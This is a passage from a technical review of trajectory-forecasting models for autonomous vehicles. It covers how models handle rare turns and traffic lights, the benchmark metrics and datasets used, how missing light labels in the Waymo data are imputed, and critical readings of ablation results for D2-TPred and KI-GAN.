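Researchers have tried several ways to ensure that the modes include turns. Early LSTM models generated the future one step at a time, and according to Zhou and colleagues, their errors tended to accumulate over long horizons. The goal-based models TNT and DenseTNT instead score candidate endpoints first, then fill in a trajectory to each likely one. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) takes its goals from the lanes available to each vehicle, so a junction with a left-turn lane produces a left-turn candidate. Its advantage over three rival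 models was larger on turning vehicles than on the test data as a whole, though "turning" meant any change of heading above 10 degrees, which includes bends in the road. Goal-based models cannot predict a goal that isn't among their candidates, such as a U-turn where the map has no lane for it.

*MultiPath* (2019) uses a fixed set of typical trajectories, called anchors. The model gives each anchor a probability and shifts it to fit the scene. Newer transformers (networks built around attention), such as MTR, use learned queries in a similar way. Each of MTR's 64 queries covers a different region where the vehicle might end up and uses the parts of the scene relevant to that region. For example, a query for the far end of the left-hand road can use that road's lanes, while a query for the road ahead uses different lanes.

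Some more recent models, such as MotionLM, build a trajectory from small movements, called tokens, much as a chatbot writes one word at a time. MotionLM picks each token based on the ones before it, and can do this for several vehicles together. If it generates 100 futures and the car stops in 18 of them, the model's probability of a stop is about 18%. Engineers don't have to specify anchors or goals, but a turn with a low probability under the model may not appear in any of the generated futures.

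The way a model represents uncertainty can also make its predictions for turns worse. Knoche and colleagues found that the original QCNet forecaster describes uncertainty along and across the vehicle's last observed heading. On a curve, those directions no longer match the vehicle's direction of travel. QCNet seems to compensate by making the uncertainty rounder and wider, so its forecast can't show that a turning car is likely to stay in its lane but may be anywhere along it.

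### Why models miss rare turns

Most of the training data contain no turns. *Learning Multiple Probabilistic Decisions from Latent World Model in Autonomous Driving* (2024) divides driving episodes by the shape of the route. Of these episodes, 59% were straight, 25% were stationary and 1% were U-turns, which leaves about 7 or 8% each for left and right turns. In Gadzhiev and Morochko's test set, 13% of road users turned.

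Best-of-K training can make this imbalance worse. Suppose 1% of cars in a certain lane make a U-turn and the others go straight on, ending up anywhere from 40 m to 80 m ahead. With five modes spread evenly over that 40 m stretch, the nearest one is on average 2 m from where a car ends up. Adding a sixth mode to the stretch would reduce this to 1.67 m, a gain of 0.33 m. If the sixth mode predicted the U-turn instead, it might reduce the error by 30 m for one car in a hundred, an average gain of 0.30 m. A model that minimizes plain distance would therefore use all six modes for going straight. Squaring the distances penalizes large errors much more, so it would make the U-turn mode worthwhile here, but not if only one car in a thousand made a U-turn.

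Right turns on red are also hard to predict because the driver must stop first, so the model's one second of history may show only a stationary car at a red light. A car that will wait for green looks the same, apart from its lane and perhaps its indicator. The model can give some probability to both turning and waiting, but it may have little evidence to distinguish them until the car moves.

*Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) found that the WOMD benchmark also scored almost no vehicles that start from rest. Only about 7% of the recorded tracks count towards the benchmark score, because Waymo selects the more interesting ones. Road users that stood still during the observed second and then moved made up 18% of all tracks but about 0.08% of the scored ones. This group would include many of the vehicles waiting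 at a light when it turns green.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues then compared three forecasting methods on vehicles that started from rest. The average error was 0.82 m for constant velocity, 0.83 m for an LSTM, and 1.06 m for MotionCNN, a model that had come third in Waymo's 2021 contest and was allowed six predictions per trajectory. Constant velocity had the lowest error even though it predicts that a stationary car will never move. Most of these vehicles probably stayed still for much of the eight seconds, so predicting no movement added little to the average error. MotionCNN was at a disadvantage because it was trained only on the selected tracks, but the result also shows that a method can have a low average error and still miss the event that matters here, a stationary car starting to move.

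### A score that gives rare turns more weight

WOMD's main score is mean average precision, or mAP, which Ettinger and colleagues adapted from object detection in photographs. It depends on both the trajectories and their confidence scores, and it treats different manoeuvres separately. The benchmark's rules, in Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, group vehicles by which of eight trajectory shapes they actually followed: stationary, straight, straight but bearing left or right, a left or right turn, or a U-turn in either direction.

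Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* counts a forecast as a hit or a miss depending on how far it is from the vehicle's actual position. For a vehicle that starts out faster than 11 m/s, a hit must be within 2 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways at three seconds, 3.6 m and 1.8 m at five seconds, and 6 m and 3 m at eight seconds. The limits shrink for slower vehicles, to half of these values below 1.4 m/s. They are fairly strict, since the "goes" mode in the first section's table, which had the right manoeuvre but was 1 m/s too slow, would be a miss at all three times if the error continued.

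In the next example, two cars turn left, and a model gives each two modes. The table lists the four forecasts from most to least confident. Precision is the share of forecasts listed so far that are hits, and recall is the share of cars with a hit so far.

| Confidence | Forecast | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Car A goes straight | Miss | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Car B turns left | Hit | 50% | 50% |
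| 0.3 | Car B goes straight | Miss | 33% | 50% |
| 0.2 | Car A turns left | Hit | 50% | 100% |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve after its dips are smoothed out, and here it is 0.5. If the model had given car A's left turn 0.8 and its straight path 0.2, both hits would have ranked above the misses and the average precision would have been 1. The trajectories would be identical, so minADE would be the same in both cases. The two metrics also differed when Ettinger and colleagues let their LSTM make more guesses. Its minADE kept improving, but its mAP peaked at three guesses for the shorter horizons and at six for the eight-second horizon.

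The final step in computing mAP is to average over the eight trajectory shapes, which gives rare turns more weight. If one vehicle in a hundred makes a U-turn, cutting its error from 15 m to 1 m lowers the overall minADE by only 14 cm. But if the average precision for left U-turns rises from 0 to 0.4, mAP rises by 0.05, which is more than the gap between many leading models. The drawback of weighting the shapes equally is that a handful of U-turns can influence the score as much as thousands of straight trajectories, so the score depends more on chance.

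These shapes are of limited use for studying traffic lights. A car that brakes for a red light after 45 m and one that drives through should both count as "straight", along with cars on open road. A model that confuses stopping with driving through gets a lower score, because the two end positions are too far apart for one forecast to match both. But if most straight trajectories are nowhere near a signal, a model could predict stops badly and still score well on the straight shape.

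### Current results

Waymo's *Challenges* says there is no formal contest in 2026, though the leaderboards remain open. They rank models by soft mAP, which ignores extra correct predictions for the same vehicle, whereas mAP counts them as errors. The table combines test results reported by Knoche and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. It includes two models from 2025, IMPACT and DriveGPT, as well as MTR v3, which won the 2024 contest. DriveGPT generates motion token by token. An ensemble combines several trained models. The scores are averaged across vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and across predictions three, five and eight seconds ahead.

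| Model | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveGPT | 0.380 | 12.4% | 1.06 m |
| Zhou and colleagues' ModeSeq, single model | 0.449 | 12.4% | 1.08 m |
| IMPACT, ensemble | 0.480 | 10.9% | 1.13 m |
| MTR v3, ensemble, also uses laser-scanner data | 0.497 | 11.0% | 1.11 m |
| Knoche and colleagues' DONUT-NLL, endpoints chosen for coverage | 0.502 | 9.0% | 1.33 m |
| The same DONUT-NLL, endpoints chosen for distance | 0.165 | 12.0% | 1.03 m |

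DONUT-NLL has the highest soft mAP and the lowest minFDE in the table, but with two different sets of six forecasts. Both sets, shown in the last two rows, come from the same distribution predicted by one trained model. Placing several endpoints close together where the vehicle is most likely to be lowers minFDE, while spreading them out to cover different outcomes raises soft mAP. Changing only this choice lowered soft mAP from 0.502 to 0.165, a much larger difference than any between rival models. An experiment that adds or removes an input, such as the colour of the light, could therefore give quite different results depending on which score is reported and what the model was trained to do well on.

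These forecasts are also not ready for a planner to use. Knoche and colleagues choose endpoints separately for three, five and eight seconds, then join them by rank, so a single "trajectory" can pass through positions from different predicted futures. They intend the method for evaluation and suggest giving a planner its own method for using the full distribution.

Forecasting two interacting road users together is harder than forecasting each separately. Zhou and colleagues' system won Waymo's 2025 contest for this with a soft mAP of 0.298. It scored highest for vehicles, at 0.411, compared with 0.177 for cyclists. Zhou and colleagues don't report scores by manoeuvre, so their results don't show how well the system predicts left turns.

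## What recorded traffic contains, and how often the light is missing or wrong

A forecasting model can learn how a red light affects traffic only if its training recordings include the correct colour of the light for each vehicle's lane. Few recordings include this for every vehicle, and what is missing depends mostly on where the sensors were.

### Recording the lights

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD) comes from sensors on Waymo's cars. Ettinger and colleagues searched a much larger archive for interactions such as merges, turns across traffic and close passes, and kept 20-second clips of them. Each clip lists traffic signals, the lanes they control and their colours. The cars' cameras see mainly the lights for their own approach, because a signal head faces the drivers it controls and only its side or back is visible from other approaches.

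A drone can see every vehicle in the junction, but it can't see the colours of the lights from above. In *SIND*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2022) recorded the SinD dataset by flying a drone 75 m above one intersection in Tianjin and filming the lights with a second camera on the pavement. The dataset covers seven hours of traffic, with 13,248 road users and the states of eight lights. Left-turning and through traffic share a green there, so the recordings contain many permissive left turns.

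Two newer datasets extend this approach. For *FLUID* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues recorded about five hours of traffic at three intersections in Xuancheng, also in China, and labelled the lights by hand from ground video. They logged one colour per second and synchronized their cameras only to the nearest second. A car at 15 m/s travels 15 m in that time. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers six intersections in four Chinese cities.

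*V2X-Seq* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took the lights' colours directly from the signals at 28 Beijing intersections, without using cameras. It recorded the colours ten times a second, along with the time remaining before the next change, and combined them with tracks from roadside sensors and from vehicles. But the 80,000 scenes that show only a vehicle's own view have no traffic-light data.

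| Dataset | Place | Hours | Source of the light's colour | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOMD | Six US cities | 574 | Cameras on Waymo's cars | Lights for other approaches |
| SinD | One intersection in Tianjin | 7 | Ground camera | Only one site |
| FLUID | Three intersections in Xuancheng | 5 | Ground cameras, labelled by hand | Light times good only to about a second |
| SinD 2.0 | Six intersections in four Chinese cities | 22.8 | Signal timing matched to the drone video | Few sites |
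| V2X-Seq | 28 intersections in Beijing | 672 | The signals themselves | No lights in vehicle-only scenes |

Several widely used datasets have no light states. Ettinger and colleagues list nuScenes, the original Argoverse and INTERACTION among them, so the nuScenes results in the previous section came from models that weren't given the light's colour. INTERACTION includes signalized intersections, but Xu and colleagues found no signal information in it. In their comparison table, Li and colleagues list both nuScenes and INTERACTION as having light information, which is probably a mistake. They also list Argoverse 2, which the older comparisons don't cover. Another large dataset, nuPlan, does have light states, but according to Yu and colleagues its makers estimated them afterwards from the flow of traffic.

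Recordings with accurate light data may still not transfer to another place. In China, a driver who crosses the stop line after the light turns yellow and keeps going commits a violation, but most American states allow it. In the seven hours of SinD recordings, Xu and colleagues counted 122 cars that did this and 29 that ran a red. Bicycles and motorcycles ran 1,770 reds, so a model trained on SinD would learn that a red light is weak evidence that a two-wheeler will stop.

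Local habits also affect who gives way. At one of the FLUID intersections, Chen and colleagues identified 922 encounters on green between a left-turning vehicle and one going straight. The left-turning vehicle yielded in 502 of them and the through vehicle in 415, with five unclear. In SinD 2.0, the median gap that turning drivers accepted ranged from 3.6 s at the Changchun site to 7.55 s at one in Chongqing, though the Chongqing sample was small. A model trained on left turns in Changchun would predict that drivers take gaps that most of the Californian drivers in Ragland's study refused.

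### Estimating the lights that WOMD lacks

WOMD is the main dataset for forecasting research, so its gaps affect many experiments. In *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan measured these gaps and tried to fill them. They processed more than 530,000 nine-second scenes, of which over 360,000 involve traffic signals. The scenes must overlap, since end to end they would last more than twice WOMD's 574 hours.

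In WOMD's original data, 71.7% of signal states were missing or unknown, counting one state per lane every tenth of a second. The cameras' limited view could explain nearly all of this, because cameras that captured only one approach to a four-way intersection would miss about 75% of the states. An experiment that adds these original lights to a model therefore tests only a partial set, and its average result may understate how much knowing the lights' colour helps.

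Some of the recorded colours were also wrong. In one scene, several cars crossed the stop line at speed while their recorded light was red. At least one vehicle appeared to run a red light in 15.7% of the scenes with signals. Hu cites a count of 3.2 violations per hour. At that rate, only about 0.8% of nine-second scenes would contain one, so most of the apparent violations were probably labelling errors.

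To correct the lights, Yan and colleagues first had to find the intersections, which WOMD's map doesn't mark. Their program finds lanes that start at the same point and fan out, or that come from different directions and merge. It groups these lanes into intersections and treats a group as signalized if any lane in it has a light record. It uses the lanes' starting points as the stop lines.

The program then infers each light's color from the traffic it controls. For each movement, such as the left turn from one approach, it averages the acceleration and speed of vehicles within one second of the moment in question. It generally gives more weight to vehicles near the stop line and ignores those turning right, which are often allowed to go on red. Acceleration above 0.5 m/s² suggests green, and braking harder than 2 m/s² suggests red. If neither applies, the program uses speed: above 3.5 m/s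 suggests green, below 0.5 m/s suggests red, and anything between leaves the light unknown.

The program uses this estimate where WOMD has no colour. It also replaces a recorded colour that contradicts the estimate if the evidence is strong enough, and a single vehicle close to the line can be enough.

These estimates may still contain impossible combinations, such as green for two streams that cross. American signals mostly follow a standard scheme that allows only certain movements to have green together. For a typical four-way intersection, Yan and colleagues list ten allowed patterns. The program scores each pattern $x$ by

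$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, [\,m_i = x_i\,],$$

where $m_i$ is the colour estimated or recorded for movement $i$, $x_i$ is its colour in the pattern, and $w_i$ is the strength of the evidence. The bracket equals 1 if the colours match and 0 if they don't. The program picks the pattern with the highest score and breaks ties by choosing the one that contradicts the least evidence. If several still tie, it keeps the previous pattern where possible.

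Suppose northbound cars are driving straight through, an eastbound car is waiting, and nobody else is near the intersection. Northbound through traffic must have green, but three signal patterns fit this evidence. The light could also be green for only southbound through traffic, only northbound left turns, or every other north–south movement. The program therefore can't determine the southbound light, just as a driver can't always infer the oncoming light from their own.

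The program then removes reds and greens that last three seconds or less between two periods of the other colour. Finally, it changes the last two seconds of each green to yellow.

### Testing the corrected lights

The correction assigned a light colour to every lane that lacked one and cut the share of scenes with apparent red-light running from 15.7% to 2.9%. The 2.9% covers all movements, including those that had no recorded light before, so there were more movements in which a violation could appear. The rate also stayed below the original when Yan and colleagues counted only vehicles that crossed well after the light turned red, using cutoffs of up to five seconds.

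This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same trajectories are used to infer the lights and to check them. A program that assigns green lights to moving cars will find few cars moving on red, even if those lights are wrong. The remaining 2.9% is more than three times the rate that Hu's figure implies. Some of those cases may be real violations, since Waymo selected its clips for unusual interactions, but others are probably remaining errors.

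The method can also erase real violations. Suppose a car runs a red at 15 m/s at an otherwise empty intersection. Under the published formulas, the car counts as full evidence of a green for about four and a half seconds, from a second before it comes within 30 m of the stop line until a second after it is 8 m past. This evidence is enough to change a correctly recorded red to green, and it lasts too long for the smoothing step to undo the change. Crossing traffic or cars waiting in the next lane could outweigh it, so violations in busy scenes are more likely to remain in the data. The corrected data are still a poor source for estimating how often drivers run reds.

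Yan and colleagues also tested the method on a simulation of an intersection in Ann Arbor, where they knew the true state of every light. They ran three signal timing plans, hid 80% of the lights on the other approaches, and changed 5% of the visible ones at random. The program got between 96.1% and 97.7% of the states right. Calling every light red would be right about 75% of the time, since two of the eight movements have green at once. But the researchers chose the program's thresholds using the same simulation, and simulated drivers are generally more obedient than real ones. Accuracy on real traffic is probably lower, particularly at intersections with five approaches or unusual layouts, which Yan and colleagues name as a weakness.

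The correction has two further problems for predicting what happens at a yellow light. One is that it adds artificial yellows, which always last two seconds and end when the program estimates that the red began. The yellow in the running example lasts 3.5 s. A model can't learn how drivers respond to the start of a yellow from labels that put the start at the wrong time.

The other problem is that the program uses a car's later motion to infer the light's current colour. In the earlier example, the oncoming car is 45 m from its line when the light turns yellow. One second later the light is still yellow, but the program infers red from that car if the driver brakes during the following second and green if the driver keeps going. The label would therefore reveal the driver's decision to a forecasting model, so an experiment with the corrected lights could overstate how much the colour helps.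 Yan and colleagues left out WOMD's test scenes because these contain only one second of motion, too little for their estimates. An autonomous vehicle on the road has the same limitation because it can't observe later motion.

A driver waiting to turn left on a permissive green causes a similar error. The car is stopped near the stop line, as it would be at a red. If no other vehicle in that lane is moving, the program may label the light red for left turns and green for through traffic. The left-turn label would then change to green roughly when the driver found a gap.

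Some researchers have avoided WOMD's lights instead of repairing them. *Nocturne* (2022), a driving simulator built from WOMD, excludes every scene with traffic lights, because the lights visible to Waymo's car may not be enough to work out the rest. This leaves mostly roundabouts, unsignalized intersections, larger roads and parking lots. By contrast, the 2025 scoring for Waymo's simulated-traffic benchmark includes a measure of traffic-light violations, according to Waymo's *sim agents*. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that this measure makes up 5% of the overall realism score. If the benchmark relies on the original labels, errors in the lights may affect some of that 5%.

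### How realistic the recorded driving is

The vehicle tracks in WOMD may be inaccurate too. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared them with traffic that the researchers filmed independently. In January 2023, a helicopter with a high-resolution camera followed driverless taxis around Phoenix and nearby Chandler. The researchers extracted tracks from the video and checked them by hand to estimate their error.

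In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues looked at headways, the times between successive cars, as queues started to move on green. For human drivers following other human drivers, the overall distribution in WOMD was not detectably different from the one in Phoenix. But the Phoenix sample had only 110 such headways, so they also used a larger set that Lin and Thomas had published in 2005, from traffic cameras at three American intersections.

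| Position in queue | Average headway, traffic cameras | Average headway, WOMD |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2.31 s | 2.89 s |
| 3rd | 2.11 s | 2.49 s |
| 4th | 1.99 s | 2.15 s |
| 5th | 1.89 s | 2.17 s |
| 6th | 1.86 s | 2.21 s |

These averages add up to 10.2 s between the first and sixth cars crossing the line in the camera data, and 11.9 s in WOMD. A model trained on WOMD might therefore predict that queues clear more slowly than they do. The difference could also come from the sites or from changes in driving since 2005, and the WOMD average for the sixth position comes from only 23 headways.

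The driverless taxis differed more clearly. In Phoenix, they started about 2 s after the human-driven car in front, sooner than in any of the 169 comparable cases in WOMD. There were only seven Phoenix cases. WOMD's driving also dates from before 2021, so newer software could explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues then compared 38 times a vehicle in Phoenix braked to a stop behind another with 775 such stops in WOMD. After correcting for error in the helicopter data, they measured how much each Phoenix stop differed from each WOMD stop in spacing, speed and relative speed. The Phoenix stops differed more from the WOMD stops than the WOMD stops did from one another (reported p < 0.0001). The p-value overstates the certainty, because the test treats 29,450 pairs as independent evidence when they come from only 38 Phoenix stops. Five of those 38 were also very improbable under a model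 of braking fitted to WOMD.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that WOMD under-represents short headways and abrupt braking. They suspect that Waymo's track processing is the cause, though they can't separate its effect from differences in city, year and software. Waymo's labelling system produces a smooth track by using sensor data from before and after each moment. Ettinger and colleagues chose it for its accuracy. Smoothing removes sensor noise, but it can also flatten real events. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second and a system averages over one second, the track shows a peak of only 3 m/s², the same as an unhurried stop. A forecasting model trained on such tracks would probably underestimate the probability of emergency braking.

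By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues searched for close encounters and high accelerations when they selected Waymo's clips. But they could choose only from what Waymo's cars had recorded, and Li and colleagues describe near misses and aggressive manoeuvres as exceedingly rare in recordings of ordinary traffic.

Li and colleagues report 32,682 "safety-critical events" in SinD 2.0, but they define the term broadly. It covers most pairs of road users that pass through the same place less than three seconds apart, or that would collide within three seconds if they continued as they were. About 40% of the pairs they examined in SinD 2.0 qualify, and about 41% in WOMD. A left turn that clears the conflict point 2.5 s before the oncoming car arrives would count, although many drivers in Changchun would consider it normal. A model could be trained on thousands of these events, none of which involves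 a driver running a late red into crossing traffic.

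## Experiments that add or remove the colour of the light

Researchers usually measure how the colour of the light affects a forecast with an ablation, in which they train a model with and without the colour and compare the errors. The results vary widely. On WOMD, adding the lights reduced the average error by about 1%. On drone recordings of a single Chinese intersection, removing them made the error of a model called KI-GAN ten times larger. But the experiments also differ in how the model receives the colour, what else the researchers removed, and which vehicles they averaged over.

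### How a model receives the colour

The simplest method is to give the model a single code for the state of all the lights at the intersection. *KI-GAN* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for the Tianjin intersection in the SinD dataset. Code 1 means green for north–south traffic and red for east–west. Code 2 means yellow for north–south, code 3 means red for everyone, and codes 4 and 5 are green and yellow for east–west.

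These numbers are only labels, since "red for everyone" is not halfway between the two greens. The model therefore looks up each code in a table of learned vectors, called an embedding. Other models use one-hot encoding, which gives each state its own input, set to 1 when the state applies and 0 otherwise.

Five codes are enough in Tianjin because opposite approaches always have the same colour and left turns have no separate lights. An intersection with protected left turns would need more codes. The code doesn't identify which light a car is facing, so the model has to infer this from the car's position and direction. This relationship is easy to learn at one intersection but may not transfer to another with a different layout.

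Attaching the colour to a lane or a vehicle is a more portable method, because a red light for a car's own lane means much the same everywhere. In their WOMD experiments, Ettinger and colleagues encoded the signal states with an LSTM and joined the resulting vector to the one describing the vehicle. Such a model also needs a way to represent the absence of a light. *V2X-RECT* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives road users outside a signal's area the value −999, which no real signal can produce.

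A model can also represent lights as nodes in a graph, a network in which information passes along links between nodes. *Interaction-Based Trajectory Prediction Over a Hybrid Traffic Graph* (2020) introduces TrafficGraphNet, which has nodes for road users, stop signs, red lights and green lights. The model predicts the type of interaction each link represents and uses this to forecast trajectories. In a graph, one light can influence a whole queue of cars, and an intersection can have any number of lights.

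TrafficGraphNet also reports that editing the graph by hand after training made the model produce completely different trajectories. The colour of the light can strongly affect a trained model's forecasts even if a model trained without it would be nearly as accurate. Suppose a model predicts a stop from both the red light and the braking car ahead. Changing the light to green in its input might change the forecast completely. But in an ablation, where researchers retrain the model without any lights, it can learn to rely more on the car ahead, and its average error may barely rise.

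### A small effect on Waymo's data

Ettinger and colleagues added inputs one at a time to their baseline LSTM for WOMD. The table gives their results for vehicles eight seconds ahead, with six forecasts per vehicle. "Interactions" means a graph through which the model exchanges information between road users.

| Inputs besides the vehicle's own track | minADE | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
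| Map | 1.54 m | 32% | 0.19 |
| Map and lights | 1.52 m | 31% | 0.18 |
| Map and interactions | 1.36 m | 26% | 0.22 |
| Map, interactions and lights | 1.34 m | 25% | 0.23 |

Adding the lights reduced minADE by 2 cm, with or without interactions, whereas adding interactions reduced it by 18 cm. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that all the inputs help, but they don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, and a difference of 2 cm could be mostly chance. Adding the lights also made some other scores worse. Without interactions, it lowered mAP from 0.23 to 0.20 for pedestrians and from 0.17 to 0.15 for cyclists.

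The choice of score probably isn't the main reason for the small effect. minADE could have hidden a real benefit because it leaves out the probabilities assigned to the predicted paths, but mAP includes them, and for vehicles it fell by 0.01 in one comparison and rose by 0.01 in the other. However, mAP is also limited here because it groups stopping at a light with driving straight through.

Ettinger and colleagues also scored the same models on pairs of interacting road users, in scenes that Waymo had selected for such interactions. Both forecasts had to be right. For pairs of vehicles, adding the lights to the input made little difference on average, reducing minADE from 2.94 m to 2.92 m without the interaction graph and from 2.45 m to 2.42 m with it.

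### D2-TPred and its extra labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *D2-TPred*, found a much larger effect. They designed their model for the abrupt changes near traffic lights, where a car may brake from cruising speed or start from rest, and may stop affecting its neighbours once it turns off.

The model uses two graphs. A spatial graph selects which vehicles can influence each other at each moment. Vehicle $j$ counts as a neighbour of vehicle $i$ only if

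$$R_{ij} = V_{ij}\, D_{ij}\, L_{ij} = 1,$$

where $V_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is within $i$'s field of view, $D_{ij}$ is 1 if it is close enough, and $L_{ij}$ is 1 if the two are in the same lane. A nearby car coming the other way therefore has no influence. The model rebuilds the graph at every time step and uses attention to weight the remaining neighbours.

The other graph links a vehicle's current state directly to several of its earlier ones. These links let the model use a brief but important event, such as the start of braking, that an LSTM's memory may lose.

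Zhang and colleagues tested the model on their own dataset, VTP-TL. They flew drones 70 to 120 m above a crossroads, a T-junction and a roundabout in China, and recorded about 150 minutes of video. They labelled the lights by hand where the video showed them and worked out the others from the signals' fixed cycles. The model used eight positions, a third of a second apart, to predict the next twelve, which cover about four seconds. The errors are in pixels, so only the relative changes can be compared with other experiments.

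Adding the traffic-light data reduced D2-TPred's average error by 18%, from 20.7 to 16.9 pixels, and its final error by 27%. All six existing models tested with the data also improved. Across the seven models, the average error fell by between 8% and 25% and the final error by between 3% and 30%. These errors are measured on the best of 20 forecasts. Twenty forecasts can easily cover both stopping and going, so gains this large are surprising if they come from the colour alone.

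These experiments probably don't isolate the effect of the light's colour. For the versions without lights, Zhang and colleagues kept only the time, the vehicle's identity and its position, so they removed every other label in the dataset along with the colour. *D2-TPred* lists the columns of the VTP-TL dataset, which include the lane, the duration of the light, whether the vehicle is in the area the light controls, whether it is first in line there, and whether it is turning left, turning right or going straight.

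The turning label could be especially helpful. If the labellers took it from the complete recording, it shows the model which way the vehicle will go, one of the main things to predict at an intersection. About 55% of the vehicles that Zhang and colleagues count in the dataset turn right, and many of them presumably don't have to wait for green. For these vehicles, knowing the turn may help more than knowing the colour. The lane also matters, because D2-TPred's spatial graph uses it to choose neighbours.

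The other ablations kept all these labels and changed parts of the model. Replacing both graphs with standard components, an attention graph and an LSTM, raised the average error from 16.9 to 21.8 pixels. That is slightly worse than the full model's error without any traffic-light data, so the graphs contributed at least as much as all the extra labels.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of encoding the light. A small feedforward network had an average error of 16.9 pixels, and an LSTM had 17.9. They suggest that an LSTM is a poor fit for a signal that changes abruptly. Ettinger and colleagues used an LSTM for their lights, which may have made their predictions somewhat less accurate. But this can't explain most of the difference between the two experiments, because D2-TPred with an LSTM encoder still had 13% less error than D2-TPred without the extra labels.

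### KI-GAN's tenfold increase

Wei and colleagues report the largest effect. Their model is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces trajectories, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from recorded ones. The generator also takes random numbers as input, so it can produce several possible futures for the same scene.

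The generator has four encoders:

- The trajectory encoder reads the vehicle's past positions.
- The motion encoder reads its speeds and accelerations.
- The physical attributes encoder reads its type, length and width.
- The traffic encoder converts the intersection's code, from 1 to 5, into a vector.

The model joins the outputs of the trajectory, motion and physical attributes encoders into one vector $H_i$ for each vehicle. It then uses a pooling step, which condenses information about any number of neighbours into a single vector of fixed length. For vehicle $i$ and neighbour $j$, let $E_{ij}$ be an embedding of their relative position and $V_i$ an embedding of vehicle $i$'s velocity. In slightly simplified form, the pooling step is

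$$W_{ij} = \text{softmax}\big(f(E_{ij}, V_i)\big), \qquad P_i = \max_j\, g\big(E_{ij},\, H_i \odot W_{ij}\big),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights $W_{ij}$ determine how much of $H_i$ passes through for each neighbour. The maximum keeps the largest value of each entry across all the neighbours. An LSTM then produces the trajectory from $P_i$, $H_i$ and the traffic vector.

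Wei and colleagues say that this method lets the model give more weight to fast or approaching vehicles. But their published formulas contain only vehicle $i$'s own velocity and features, so a neighbour affects the result only through its relative position. This may be a notation error. In their tests, replacing the pooling step with either of two older methods raised the average error from 0.05 to 0.07 or 0.08.

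Wei and colleagues trained the model on 20 segments of the SinD recordings and tested it on the other three. The table shows errors for forecasts 12 frames ahead. They don't state the unit, but it is presumably metres.

| Model | Uses the light? | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | No | 0.87 | 1.60 |
| Trajectron++ | No | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| FJMP | No | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| A model by Lee and colleagues, adapted to SinD | Yes | 0.10 | 0.21 |
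| KI-GAN | Yes | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| KI-GAN without its traffic encoder | No | 0.52 | 1.13 |

Removing the traffic encoder from KI-GAN raised its average error from 0.05 to 0.52, and Wei and colleagues attribute this increase to the importance of the light. But without information about the light, KI-GAN did worse than FJMP and Trajectron++, which never had that information. It should have done at least as well as they did, because it still had each vehicle's speed, acceleration, type and size, while the other two models, according to Wei and colleagues, relied on trajectories alone. Some of the increase must come from something else, perhaps from training settings that suited only the complete model.

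The other encoders' ablations also suggest that KI-GAN's predictions get much worse when any part is removed. According to the results table, removing the vehicle's type and size nearly tripled the average error, from 0.05 to 0.14, though a car's length and width are unlikely to contain that much information about where it will go next. Removing its speed and acceleration raised the error to 0.12. (The paper's text instead attributes the larger increase to speed and acceleration.)

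A fairer comparison might be between FJMP, the best model without the light's colour, at 0.27, and the adapted model by Lee and colleagues, at 0.10. The difference is still large, but the two models differ in much more than whether they use the light's colour.

The test was also easy. The training and test segments come from the same intersection, so the model could learn where cars stop at that site when the code is 3. Wei and colleagues note that more than half of the vehicles were stationary or moving slowly, which lowers the average error of every model. Researchers could check whether the benefit holds at unfamiliar intersections by training on some of the six sites in Li and colleagues' newer SinD 2.0 and testing on the others.

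### How far ahead did KI-GAN predict?

Wei and colleagues say that SinD has 30 frames per second and that they kept every fifteenth frame, so their 12 frames cover six seconds. But *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023) gives SinD's sampling rate as 10 frames per second, as does *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper repeats KI-GAN's scores exactly but describes the 12 frames as 1.2 seconds. If Wei and colleagues kept every fifteenth frame at 10 frames per second, their 12 frames would cover 18 seconds.

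The errors are hard to reconcile with a six-second prediction. Suppose that half of the vehicles are stationary and contribute no error, so the others have an average final error of 0.24 m. If that error comes from misjudging a constant acceleration by $a$, then $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2 = 0.24$. Over six seconds, $a$ is only 0.013 m/s², and no model could predict a driver's acceleration that precisely. Over 1.2 seconds, $a$ is 0.33 m/s², which is plausible.

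However, the ablation result looks much stranger at a horizon of 1.2 seconds. If a driver takes one second to react to a yellow light, braking at 3.75 m/s² for the remaining 0.2 seconds changes the car's position by less than 8 cm. The colour of the light can therefore add little to what the car's current motion already shows about where it will be 1.2 seconds later. Yet without the colour, the average error was 0.52 m, or about 1 m for the vehicles that were moving. For an average error of 1 m over 1.2 seconds, the predicted acceleration would have to be wrong by nearly 4 m/s², roughly the difference between cruising and hard braking. Assuming constant speed would probably have given a smaller error.

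Another comparison suggests that a model can score well on SinD without knowing the light's colour. Yin and colleagues adapted HPNet, a model developed for unsignalized intersections, to the same dataset. Its average error was 0.09 m over 12 frames and 0.11 m over 18, compared with 0.05 m and 0.11 m for KI-GAN. If the adapted HPNet had no light input, as its original use suggests, and both models used the same horizon, the light gave KI-GAN no advantage over 18 frames.

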